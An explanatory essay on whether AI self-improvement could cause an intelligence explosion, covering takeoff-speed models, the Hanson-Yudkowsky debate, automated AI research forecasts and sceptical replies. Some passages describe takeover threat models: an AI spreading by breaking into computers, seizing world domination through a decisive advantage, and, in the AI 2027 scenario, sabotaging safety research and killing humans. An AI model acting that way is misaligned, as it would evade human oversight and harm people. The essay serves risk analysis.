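A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when someone writes software able to use it well. Yudkowsky notes that our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into them. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made the AI improve only ten times faster, every later improvement to its software would benefit all ten thousand machines. An AI that had been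 improving too slowly to matter could begin to take off this way without any new insight. This assumes that the first AI capable of such growth runs on a small fraction of the world's computers.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the question of speed into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. Bostrom admits that the formula is only qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure these quantities. In practice, one would work out a system's recalcitrance by comparing the effort put in with the improvement that resulted, so the formula can't predict a takeoff by itself. It does separate the question of how much effort there will be from how much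 improvement that effort will produce.

Bostrom thinks the effort put into improving an AI system would probably grow, unless people deliberately prevented it. Once a system reached human level, it would attract much more money and many more researchers. Later it might reach a "crossover", after which most of the effort would come from the system itself, so each gain in its ability would add to the effort behind the next.

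Bostrom is less sure about recalcitrance, but he gives several reasons why it might be low around the human level. One missing insight might hold a project back for years, and finding it could suddenly take the AI from well below human ability to well above it. The gap between a dull person and Einstein looks large to us, but it may be tiny on any scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. There might also be a content overhang as well as a hardware overhang. Bostrom imagines a system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within weeks.

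Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence as d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is intelligence, *O* is optimisation power and *R* is recalcitrance. In the simpler of his two cases, the system supplies all the optimisation power, in proportion to its intelligence (*O* = *I*), and recalcitrance is a constant *k*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially, as e^(*t*/*k*). This does not guarantee a fast takeoff, because the doubling time is about 0.69*k*, which could be seconds or decades depending on *k*. If *k* were one year, intelligence would double about every eight months and take nearly seven years to grow a thousandfold.

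In the other case, recalcitrance falls as ability rises. Suppose people apply a constant effort *c*, and the system's ability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing if one combines hardware and software. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if the system keeps getting easier to improve, with *R* = 1/*I*. If the system also contributes its own effort, then *O* = *c* + *I* and d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. After the crossover, when the system contributes as much as the people do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the following three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Ability grows a thousandfold just before 18 months after the crossover, when it becomes infinite in the equation.

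Bostrom offers the two cases as illustrations and notes that physical limits would constrain growth. Ord adds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to produce than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever doing this. The assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling is a more serious problem. Bostrom infers it from a period when he supposes effort was roughly constant. If effort was rising, recalcitrance fell more slowly than he assumes, or did not fall at all. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Bostrom gives too little reason to expect recalcitrance to fall.

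### How a small lead could become a decisive one

A fast takeoff would not necessarily leave one project in charge of the world. Bostrom explains how it could with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for a project to achieve complete world domination if it chose to.

Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual time between rivals reaching the same technology. For six military and space technologies of the Cold War, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites and long-range missiles, the second superpower followed the first by one to 60 months. If AI projects are similarly spaced and a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

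Even in a takeoff of intermediate length, a modest lead might be enough. In Bostrom's example, getting from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three for the rest. A project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the leader is over the top. The example depends heavily on progress being concentrated at the end. If the system improved evenly over the year, the rival would be halfway there when the leader finished.

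*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that rivals might not notice such a process early on, because it might need few outside inputs. They would then have no chance to copy or stop it.

A system able to dominate the world might not do so. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not force other countries to submit, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike. Bostrom doubts that an AI would show the same restraint. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because they have less use for the second fortune than for the first. An AI might value additional resources as much as those it already had, and it might also be much surer of winning. Human organisations also have disloyal members and internal quarrels, problems that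 an AI need not have.

### Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

Hanson thought history suggested that the world economy might, sometime in the next century, move within several years to growth two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's. But he disputed whether one project could leave all the others behind.

Hanson thought a sudden takeoff by a single system would require a long run of powerful insights into how to design a mind. He estimated that to go from insignificance to taking over the world, a system would have to grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would increase it only a millionfold. (Yudkowsky thought the explosive part might need as little as two to six orders of magnitude, after people had spent some years bringing the system to the critical point.) Hanson saw no sign that such insights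 remained to be found. AI researchers seemed to him to be rearranging a few old ideas, and he thought their systems lacked content, by which he meant the particular knowledge and habits of attention that make a mind useful. Lenat had drawn the same lesson from EURISKO and gone on to build Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts entered by hand.

Hanson compared intelligence to the quality of a city. He argued that New York is great because of countless details that nobody fully understands, and that no theory of cities would let someone suddenly build a far better one. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a few major parts that does a definite job. He dismissed Cyc altogether, saying that a chimpanzee can learn to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" without learning any geography. He thought intelligence was mainly the ability to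 learn, and that a system with this ability could soon pick up the content for itself.

Hanson also argued that innovations leak. Firms mostly fail to keep secrets, and they buy from one another and adopt common standards, so a leader rarely stays far ahead in everything. He thought the closest anyone had come to a self-improving project was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed, and others developed the ideas.

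Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's output did little to increase his team's ability, since their brains stayed the same. He also thought AIs would have trouble trading what they knew. Two AIs built on different principles might both learn to recognise an apple but store the concept in incompatible forms, so each would find it easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement to the other. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out incompatible and that commercial developers then settle on standards. Yudkowsky also cited the US National Security Agency as proof that an organisation can keep secrets if it is willing to commit the resources.

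Finally, Hanson argued from the history of economic growth. Farming and industry each brought much faster growth, and in both cases latecomers also made large gains. Yudkowsky objected that people had the same brains throughout this growth, so it gave little evidence of what would happen when brains improve. He also complained that people who argue from past cases all pick different ones. Kurzweil used trends in computer chips, Hanson used farming and industry, and someone else had compared the singularity to religious beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true.

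Hanson replied that theories about the distant future are very easy to invent, so we should rely on ideas that have already worked in familiar cases. This is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence. It gives less support to Hanson's own forecast, because nobody had tested his growth models on self-improving minds either.

Yudkowsky also argued that people would fall hopelessly behind even if Hanson was right and a whole community of AIs improved together by trading discoveries, because biological brains could not install the improvements. When the two men debated in person in 2011, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, with many more people undecided.

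### What deep learning has done to the argument

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw that large neural networks would produce the most capable AI. When people asked Yudkowsky whether he was using neural networks, he told them, "I think emphatically not". Hanson preferred a scenario in which computers ran copies of scanned human brains. Results from deep learning, the training of large networks on large amounts of data, have since provided some support for each man's position.

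Hanson was right that content matters, since language models became capable by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing. But Cyc's builders had entered its content by hand, whereas a fairly simple and general training method extracted what language models learned from raw text, much as Yudkowsky expected a good learner to do. The leading systems are also generalists, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that an AI with humanlike ability in a job such as biology research would have to be able to learn many other jobs. In 2017 he claimed further support from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson was unconvinced, because Go is a narrow game with fixed rules.

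General AI systems have improved in a way that fits Yudkowsky's picture less well. In 2008 he described a hypothetical AI that researchers improve fairly smoothly to average human ability while it remains unable to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him "to some degree". His description fits the language models of the early 2020s reasonably well. He also said that such a system should not be able to keep improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion, and that prediction is still open.

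In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky expected the first AI that really worked to run on a single ordinary processor. But companies train their best models for months on many thousands of specialised chips, which leaves much less idle hardware for a new system to spread into. Bostrom had allowed for this possibility and gave it as a reason not to rule out a slow takeoff. Companies also train language models on most of the available text before the models reach human level, which uses up much of Bostrom's content overhang. A reader in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his chapter, had already suggested that the hardware and content overhangs were probably both gone, and noted that they were one-off gains anyway. Some of the hardware overhang remains, because the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it.

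A neural network's abilities lie in billions of weights that neither people nor the network itself can yet read like ordinary program code. An AI can write better training software, but getting the full benefit usually requires training a new model, which makes each cycle of self-improvement much longer than Yudkowsky imagined.

In Yudkowsky's 2013 example of a takeoff, a self-improving AI becomes able to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom-made ones from laboratories and uses them to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program with no general intelligence, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and no takeoff followed.

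Ideas have spread between AI developers, as Hanson expected. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, and its competitors built their businesses on it. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Google and Anthropic took about a year to produce models of similar strength. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length, and hid its detailed reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained its training method.

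Gaps of four to twelve months are well within the range of Bostrom's Cold War examples, and companies' unreleased models may be further apart than their public ones. A four-month lead could be decisive if the takeoff lasts three weeks, but if it lasts several years, a few companies will go through it at nearly the same time. The close race is therefore evidence against a single winner only to the extent that other evidence counts against a very short takeoff.

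Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), made a case for sudden takeoff in his essay *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some team would eventually get an AI whose skills extended so far beyond its training that it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and threaten the world more or less single-handedly. He pointed out that evolution never trained people to build rockets, yet they reached the Moon. His prediction does not require the AI to rewrite its own code. Soares does not find gradual scaling reassuring, and his prediction is compatible with smooth growth in computing power and test scores. Our ancestors' brains also grew gradually, and someone who had measured only their skulls would not have predicted a Moon landing.

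Soares's argument also depends less on one company being far ahead, because any company that crossed the threshold would create the danger. It is therefore harder to refute with evidence about competition and leaks. It is also harder to test, because if there are no signs of a threshold before it is crossed, we can't tell from years of smooth progress whether it exists. The main evidence for such a threshold is still the difference between chimpanzees and people, which Hanson can explain by culture.

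Some researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously now expect a slower takeoff than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky described. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a takeoff driven by software alone, with computing power held constant. It estimates about a 40% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into four months or less, and about a 10% chance that at least ten years would.

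## The case for an explosion through automated AI research

In the view that has largely replaced Yudkowsky's, companies gradually hand AI research over to AI, and progress speeds up sharply but without a sudden jump. No single program rewrites itself overnight. Much of the case goes back to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, in which he proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

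This is slow only by Yudkowsky's standards. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, whereas doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. The research group AI Impacts notes that Bostrom had used "slow" only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. The group also compared Christiano's definition with economic history and found that, as far as anyone can estimate, world output has almost never doubled in a given number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only exceptions seem to be before 3000 BC.

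Christiano's main reason for expecting a slow takeoff was that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If the worse version is nearly as valuable and many people are trying, someone will build it first. So he expected AI that could raise annual growth to perhaps 50% to arrive years before AI that could double the economy in a year. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He answered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so their uselessness at it is weak evidence about early AI systems, which engineers will select for usefulness at every step.

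A slow takeoff in this sense could still be very dangerous. AI would change the world sooner, because weaker systems would have enormous effects before the strongest ones appeared. Christiano treated such rapid growth as a sign of other upheavals, including large military advantages. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

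Yudkowsky argued in reply that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have much less than 10% of the effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so growth would stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone.

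Events since then support Christiano's claim that imperfect AI would be valuable. By early 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year into the range of $10 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, and it may be the wrong measure, because an AI company's research could speed up enormously while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

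### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson avoided this problem by measuring what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations could make the change profitably within a year. He estimated that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

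The model treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the increase needed in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. The speed depends on how fast algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and companies increase their spending.

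With people doing all the research, crossing this gap took eight years in a simple version of the model and twelve in a more careful one. When Davidson let AI do a growing share of the research, the twelve years fell to five. Across many runs with different assumptions, the median takeoff lasted about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. For research tasks in software and hardware alone, the median was longer, 4.3 years, because AI reaches the 20% mark earlier in those tasks.

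Davidson expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year. AI workers would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold, and algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

Automated AI research could lead to an explosion without a sudden jump in progress. Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) gives about a 15% chance that, even with continuous progress, AI would take less than a year to go from being able to automate 20% of work to 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which would be gradual but terrifying. Davidson gave about a 40% chance to a takeoff of more than five years, mainly because AI might be much better at some tasks than others. It could use its speed and memory to automate a fifth of all work and still be far from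 automating the rest.

Davidson's numbers are now mostly of historical interest. His median date for human-level AI was 2043, and he did not account for data or for delays in developing and deploying new systems. But later forecasters kept much of his method.

### Millions of researchers on the same chips

The 2023 model relied on cheaper chips and growing budgets as well as better software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth asked what would happen with better software alone. They imagined an AI that could replace any remote worker in AI research, and a supply of chips that stopped growing the day this AI appeared.

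The company would immediately have far more researchers, so progress would be much faster than today. Eth and Davidson concluded that the gains would probably exceed the growing difficulty of research, so progress would keep accelerating.

Chan and colleagues estimated how many automated researchers an AI company could run. OpenAI alone has enough chips to produce about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text about as long as a short word) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens per attempt, with attempts lasting up to eight hours. If one attempt counts as a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much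 to run as today's models.

Chan and colleagues argue that the extra researchers could matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This does not settle whether adding researchers would speed progress up much, since a factory can be crippled by losing most of its workers and still gain little from hiring more.

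Better software also enlarges this workforce almost at once, because the same chips can then run more copies. Forethought estimated that algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every six months for both training and running language models. Even if that pace never increased, the same chips could run a hundred times as many AI researchers after about forty months, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

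Other technologies also help to improve themselves, as when engineers use computers to design better chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it can take over so much of the research. Each improvement speeds up the part of the research that AI does, so improvements have a larger effect as that part grows.

They also calculate how fast progress might accelerate once AI does all the research. They start from an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Using an average of published estimates of the returns to research effort, they find that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months and make software roughly 500 times as efficient. Progress by then would be more than ten times as fast as today.

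This calculation starts at today's pace, although millions of new researchers would presumably raise the pace immediately. But it leaves out every obstacle except the growing difficulty of research.

### Why AI research may come first, and what could slow it

Chan and colleagues think AI companies may automate their own research before most other work. AI research takes place mainly on computers and has many clear measures of success, such as whether a program runs faster. The companies also know this work better than any other and have unmatched data on it, and automating it would give them a large advantage over their rivals. Davidson wrote in 2023 that they would also face fewer regulations when using AI internally than when selling it. A tentative extrapolation of METR's time horizons suggests that by mid-2028 AI could do research projects that take people months.

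Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could hold the loop back:

- Research gets harder as people make the easy discoveries, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or find that it cannot be split up.
- Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and the supply of either may grow too slowly.
- Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up everything that depends on them.
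- Some steps, such as large training runs, take a long time however clever the researchers are.

They think that the evidence on the difficulty of research points towards an explosion, but that the evidence on computing power is mixed. They have only indirect evidence on tasks that are hard to automate, and no direct evidence of how much the slow steps would matter. They conclude that an explosion is consistent with what is known so far, which is a much weaker claim than predicting one.

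Companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast that AI is improving. They also propose developing ways to limit how quickly companies scale up automated research, and preparing emergency plans. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite.

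Many existing proposals would regulate AI by the amount of computing power used to train it. Forethought points out that if software improves fast enough, a dangerous system might need much less computing power than the threshold these proposals set.

### The story told in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turns the argument into a story with dated events. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted to work out in detail what others discussed only in general terms.

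The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI has sped up progress in AI software to 1.5 times the rate people would achieve alone. In early 2027, AI is close to doing all of OpenBrain's programming, and China steals the company's leading model, which intensifies the race. Within about a year, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence. Meanwhile, signs emerge that the AI is trying to sabotage research into its own safety, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down.

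Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote two endings for AI 2027. In the one they thought more likely, the company races on, robots build more robots, and by 2030 the AI controls almost everything and kills nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, a delay of a few months is enough to make the American AI safe. They tried to write a happy ending that depended less on luck but could not find one that seemed realistic.

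The forecast behind the story has four milestones. The first is a "superhuman coder", an AI worth as much to a company as thirty copies of each of its programmers, all working thirty times faster. The second is an AI that is better than people at every part of AI research, the third is one that is far better still, and the fourth is superintelligence.

For each step, the authors guessed how long people would need without AI's help and divided that by how much the AI would speed up research. As Lifland remembered the figures, people would need about three years to get from the superhuman coder to the next milestone, and the coder would make research five times as fast, so the step would take about seven months. The authors based the multipliers on surveys and rough calculations. Their guesses about how long people would need were even rougher, which Lifland considers the method's biggest weakness.

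### Mistakes in the model

The forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive was even more open to dispute. It extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizon and allowed each doubling to take less time than the last. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the duration of the first, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. Lifland said the first model used 90% because it seemed roughly reasonable.

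The date depends heavily on this choice. A reader replying to the blogger titotal, who had criticised the original model, ran a newer version from December 2025 with every doubling equally hard, and full automation of programming did not arrive until 2042. Lifland told AXRP that such forecasts will unavoidably depend on intuition until people agree on which trend to extend and how far it has to go.

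He also admitted a mistake that made the forecast too fast. The first model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast, ignoring that improvements get harder to find. Lifland gives the extreme case of an AI that makes research a million times faster but arrives when algorithms are almost as efficient as they can be. Researchers would make very little progress with it then, though they would make enormous progress with it today.

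The newer model corrects this and separates programming from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Lifland expects that a very fast explosion would come mostly from better taste, which gets more out of each experiment. As he recalled, the model gives a speed-up of only about 15 times even with unlimited programming labour, because computing power for experiments is limited.

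### How the dates have moved

The year in the title of AI 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI when the writing began, not a firm prediction. He had moved his estimate later by the time it was published. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the published model gave December 2028.

In early 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors had pushed back their forecasts, to the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and to 2034 for superintelligence. The authors replied that the press had misrepresented them and that they had never been confident about 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

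Their dates soon moved earlier again. They now forecast the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. This is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributed this to AI improving at programming faster than they had expected.

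AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again in its next update. It judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90% of the pace in the story, and that at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. It also tried a new method based on uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 then takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

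This method gave a date similar to those from two other methods, one based on time horizons and the other on company revenue. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured ones that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the model was too confident and lowered the estimated chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

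### Who expects what

The researchers who defend this view are closely connected. Davidson and Eth are both among Chan's co-authors, and Lifland says the AI Futures Project's newer model follows a pattern similar to Davidson's. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Their estimates are also hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Source | What it times | Estimate |
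|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | From AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all | About 3 years |
| Open Philanthropy | From human-level AI to superintelligence | Less than 1 year |
| AXRP, on *AI 2027* | From automated programming to superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Chan and colleagues | From full automation of AI research to progress ten times as fast as today | About 1.5 years, if nothing else holds it back |

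They also differ about the size of the explosion. In *AI 2027*, progress continues until AI is much better than people at every cognitive task. Chan and colleagues allow that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Forethought estimates a 40% chance that three years of progress would fit into four months, so a smaller explosion, or none, is more likely than not.

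The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree about how long takeoff would last. Very fast takeoffs are now less likely in their model because it includes the time needed to train each new system. Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because AI could also speed up chip design and production. Halstead agrees that this could shorten the longest takeoffs, but he gives a 25% chance that steps missing from the model would make it take at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at almost everything.

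## The case that self-improvement will not run away

Most sceptics of the intelligence explosion accept that AI will help to improve AI, but they doubt that each gain would lead to another for long enough to take AI far beyond human ability. Many of them criticise the version of the argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), which sets it out in numbered steps so that an opponent would have to say which step fails.

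### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that it will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that. He makes each claim on the condition that no "defeater", such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents it. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

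The move from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, meaning a way of making intelligent systems that its users can easily improve. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because developers who had trained a human-level system could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument. It depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring equal gains in design ability. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first system. Chalmers's argument only requires the thesis to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

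Chalmers also restated the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version needs only an ability that amplifies itself, as programming skill might, and a second ability that we care about, such as science or warfare, that rises with the first. He thought diminishing returns were the most serious obstacle within the process itself, but that people or the AI systems themselves were more likely to prevent an explosion by choosing not to continue.

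### Where the burden of proof falls

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), by a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is the fullest attack on this argument. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that its general intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude.

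At 2% annual growth, a quantity takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubles every two years, it takes twenty. Most defenders of the intelligence explosion argument therefore assume faster than exponential growth, and they also have to assume that it lasts. Thorstad uses world population to warn that it may not. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026 if the pattern continued. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

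Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis starts out improbable, so its defenders need very strong evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations or proof that such growth is physically possible. Chalmers had divided the burden of proof more evenly. He thought defenders must argue that no obstacle will stop the process, and opponents must identify one that will.

Thorstad's demand is fair when the claim is that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, because the trend has to hold the whole way. It has less force against a smaller claim, such as Forethought's scenario of three years of AI progress in four months. That scenario requires the pace to rise about ninefold and stay there for those four months, which is unusual but much less extreme than a population going to infinity. A low probability is also not a reason to ignore the possibility, so someone who accepted Thorstad's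 whole case could still give an explosion a chance of a few percent and want governments to prepare for it.

### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fish get harder to catch in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Thorstad does not think automated researchers would escape this, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

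He uses the same point against Bostrom's assumption that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more capable. Bostrom supposed that the effort behind past gains was roughly constant, but research effort had to increase eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

Thorstad is right about the history, and Bostrom's inference fails as stated. But research can get harder without slowing down. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 50% more research than the one before. With a fixed staff, each doubling would take 50% longer than the last. But if AI does the research, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the next doubling takes only 75% as long. Progress would then slow only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last.

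The record of Moore's law is far from that limit. An eighteenfold increase over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15% more effort than the one before. That increase would hardly slow a system that doubled its own research effort with every doubling. The chip figures therefore refute Bostrom's assumption but not his conclusion, and the dispute depends on how quickly *software* research gets harder, which is an empirical question. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, and that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

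Thorstad argues that Bostrom's other reasons for expecting easy progress add little. He grants that a system would improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. He regards the idea that a single insight might produce superintelligence as a restatement of the hope it is supposed to support.

### Being intelligent and making something intelligent

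Thorstad has another reason for thinking that Moore's law is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. The best chip of 1972 had about 3,500 transistors and the best chip of 2022 had 114 billion, or 33 million times as many, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence works the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power, or whatever else drives it, to grow faster than exponentially.

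Whether growth is linear, however, depends on the units, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. Thorstad invited defenders to produce a plausible measure that shows exponential growth, and METR did so the following year with its time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work. That doesn't settle the matter either, since nothing makes those hours the true unit of intelligence. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against claims about minds a thousand times more intelligent than ours. It is much weaker against the claim that the same chips will run a hundred times as many automated researchers, because researchers can be counted.

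Self-improvement may also depend on something other than intelligence. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was a little better at design than the average person and produced the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

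The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made much the same objection for a wider audience in a March 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang thinks an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its unstated assumptions. One of these is that an intelligent being knows how to make something more intelligent. Chiang points out that no one with an IQ of 130 or 160 has found out how to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than building a mind better than their own.

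This is a strong objection to Good, who relied on superior intelligence alone, but a weaker one to the automation of AI research. Nobody knows how to redesign a brain, but engineers make more capable language models several times a year, using methods they can write down and teach. An AI that learned those methods would not need to work them out for itself. The loop then depends on skill at a particular job, as Chalmers's second version of the argument requires. But defenders of that version have to show that improvement at this job carries over to anything else, which Chalmers himself called a substantive open question.

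### Minds and their surroundings

Chiang thought that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole but not in individuals. The blog post *Until Its Time Comes* quotes this view and mostly accepts it. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, had based his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" on the same idea.

Chollet argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or other ordinary human abilities. People with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional lives. He thought an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. Most of our ability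 to solve problems is in our books, tools and institutions. Our brains, he wrote, "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", so better brains would not change much.

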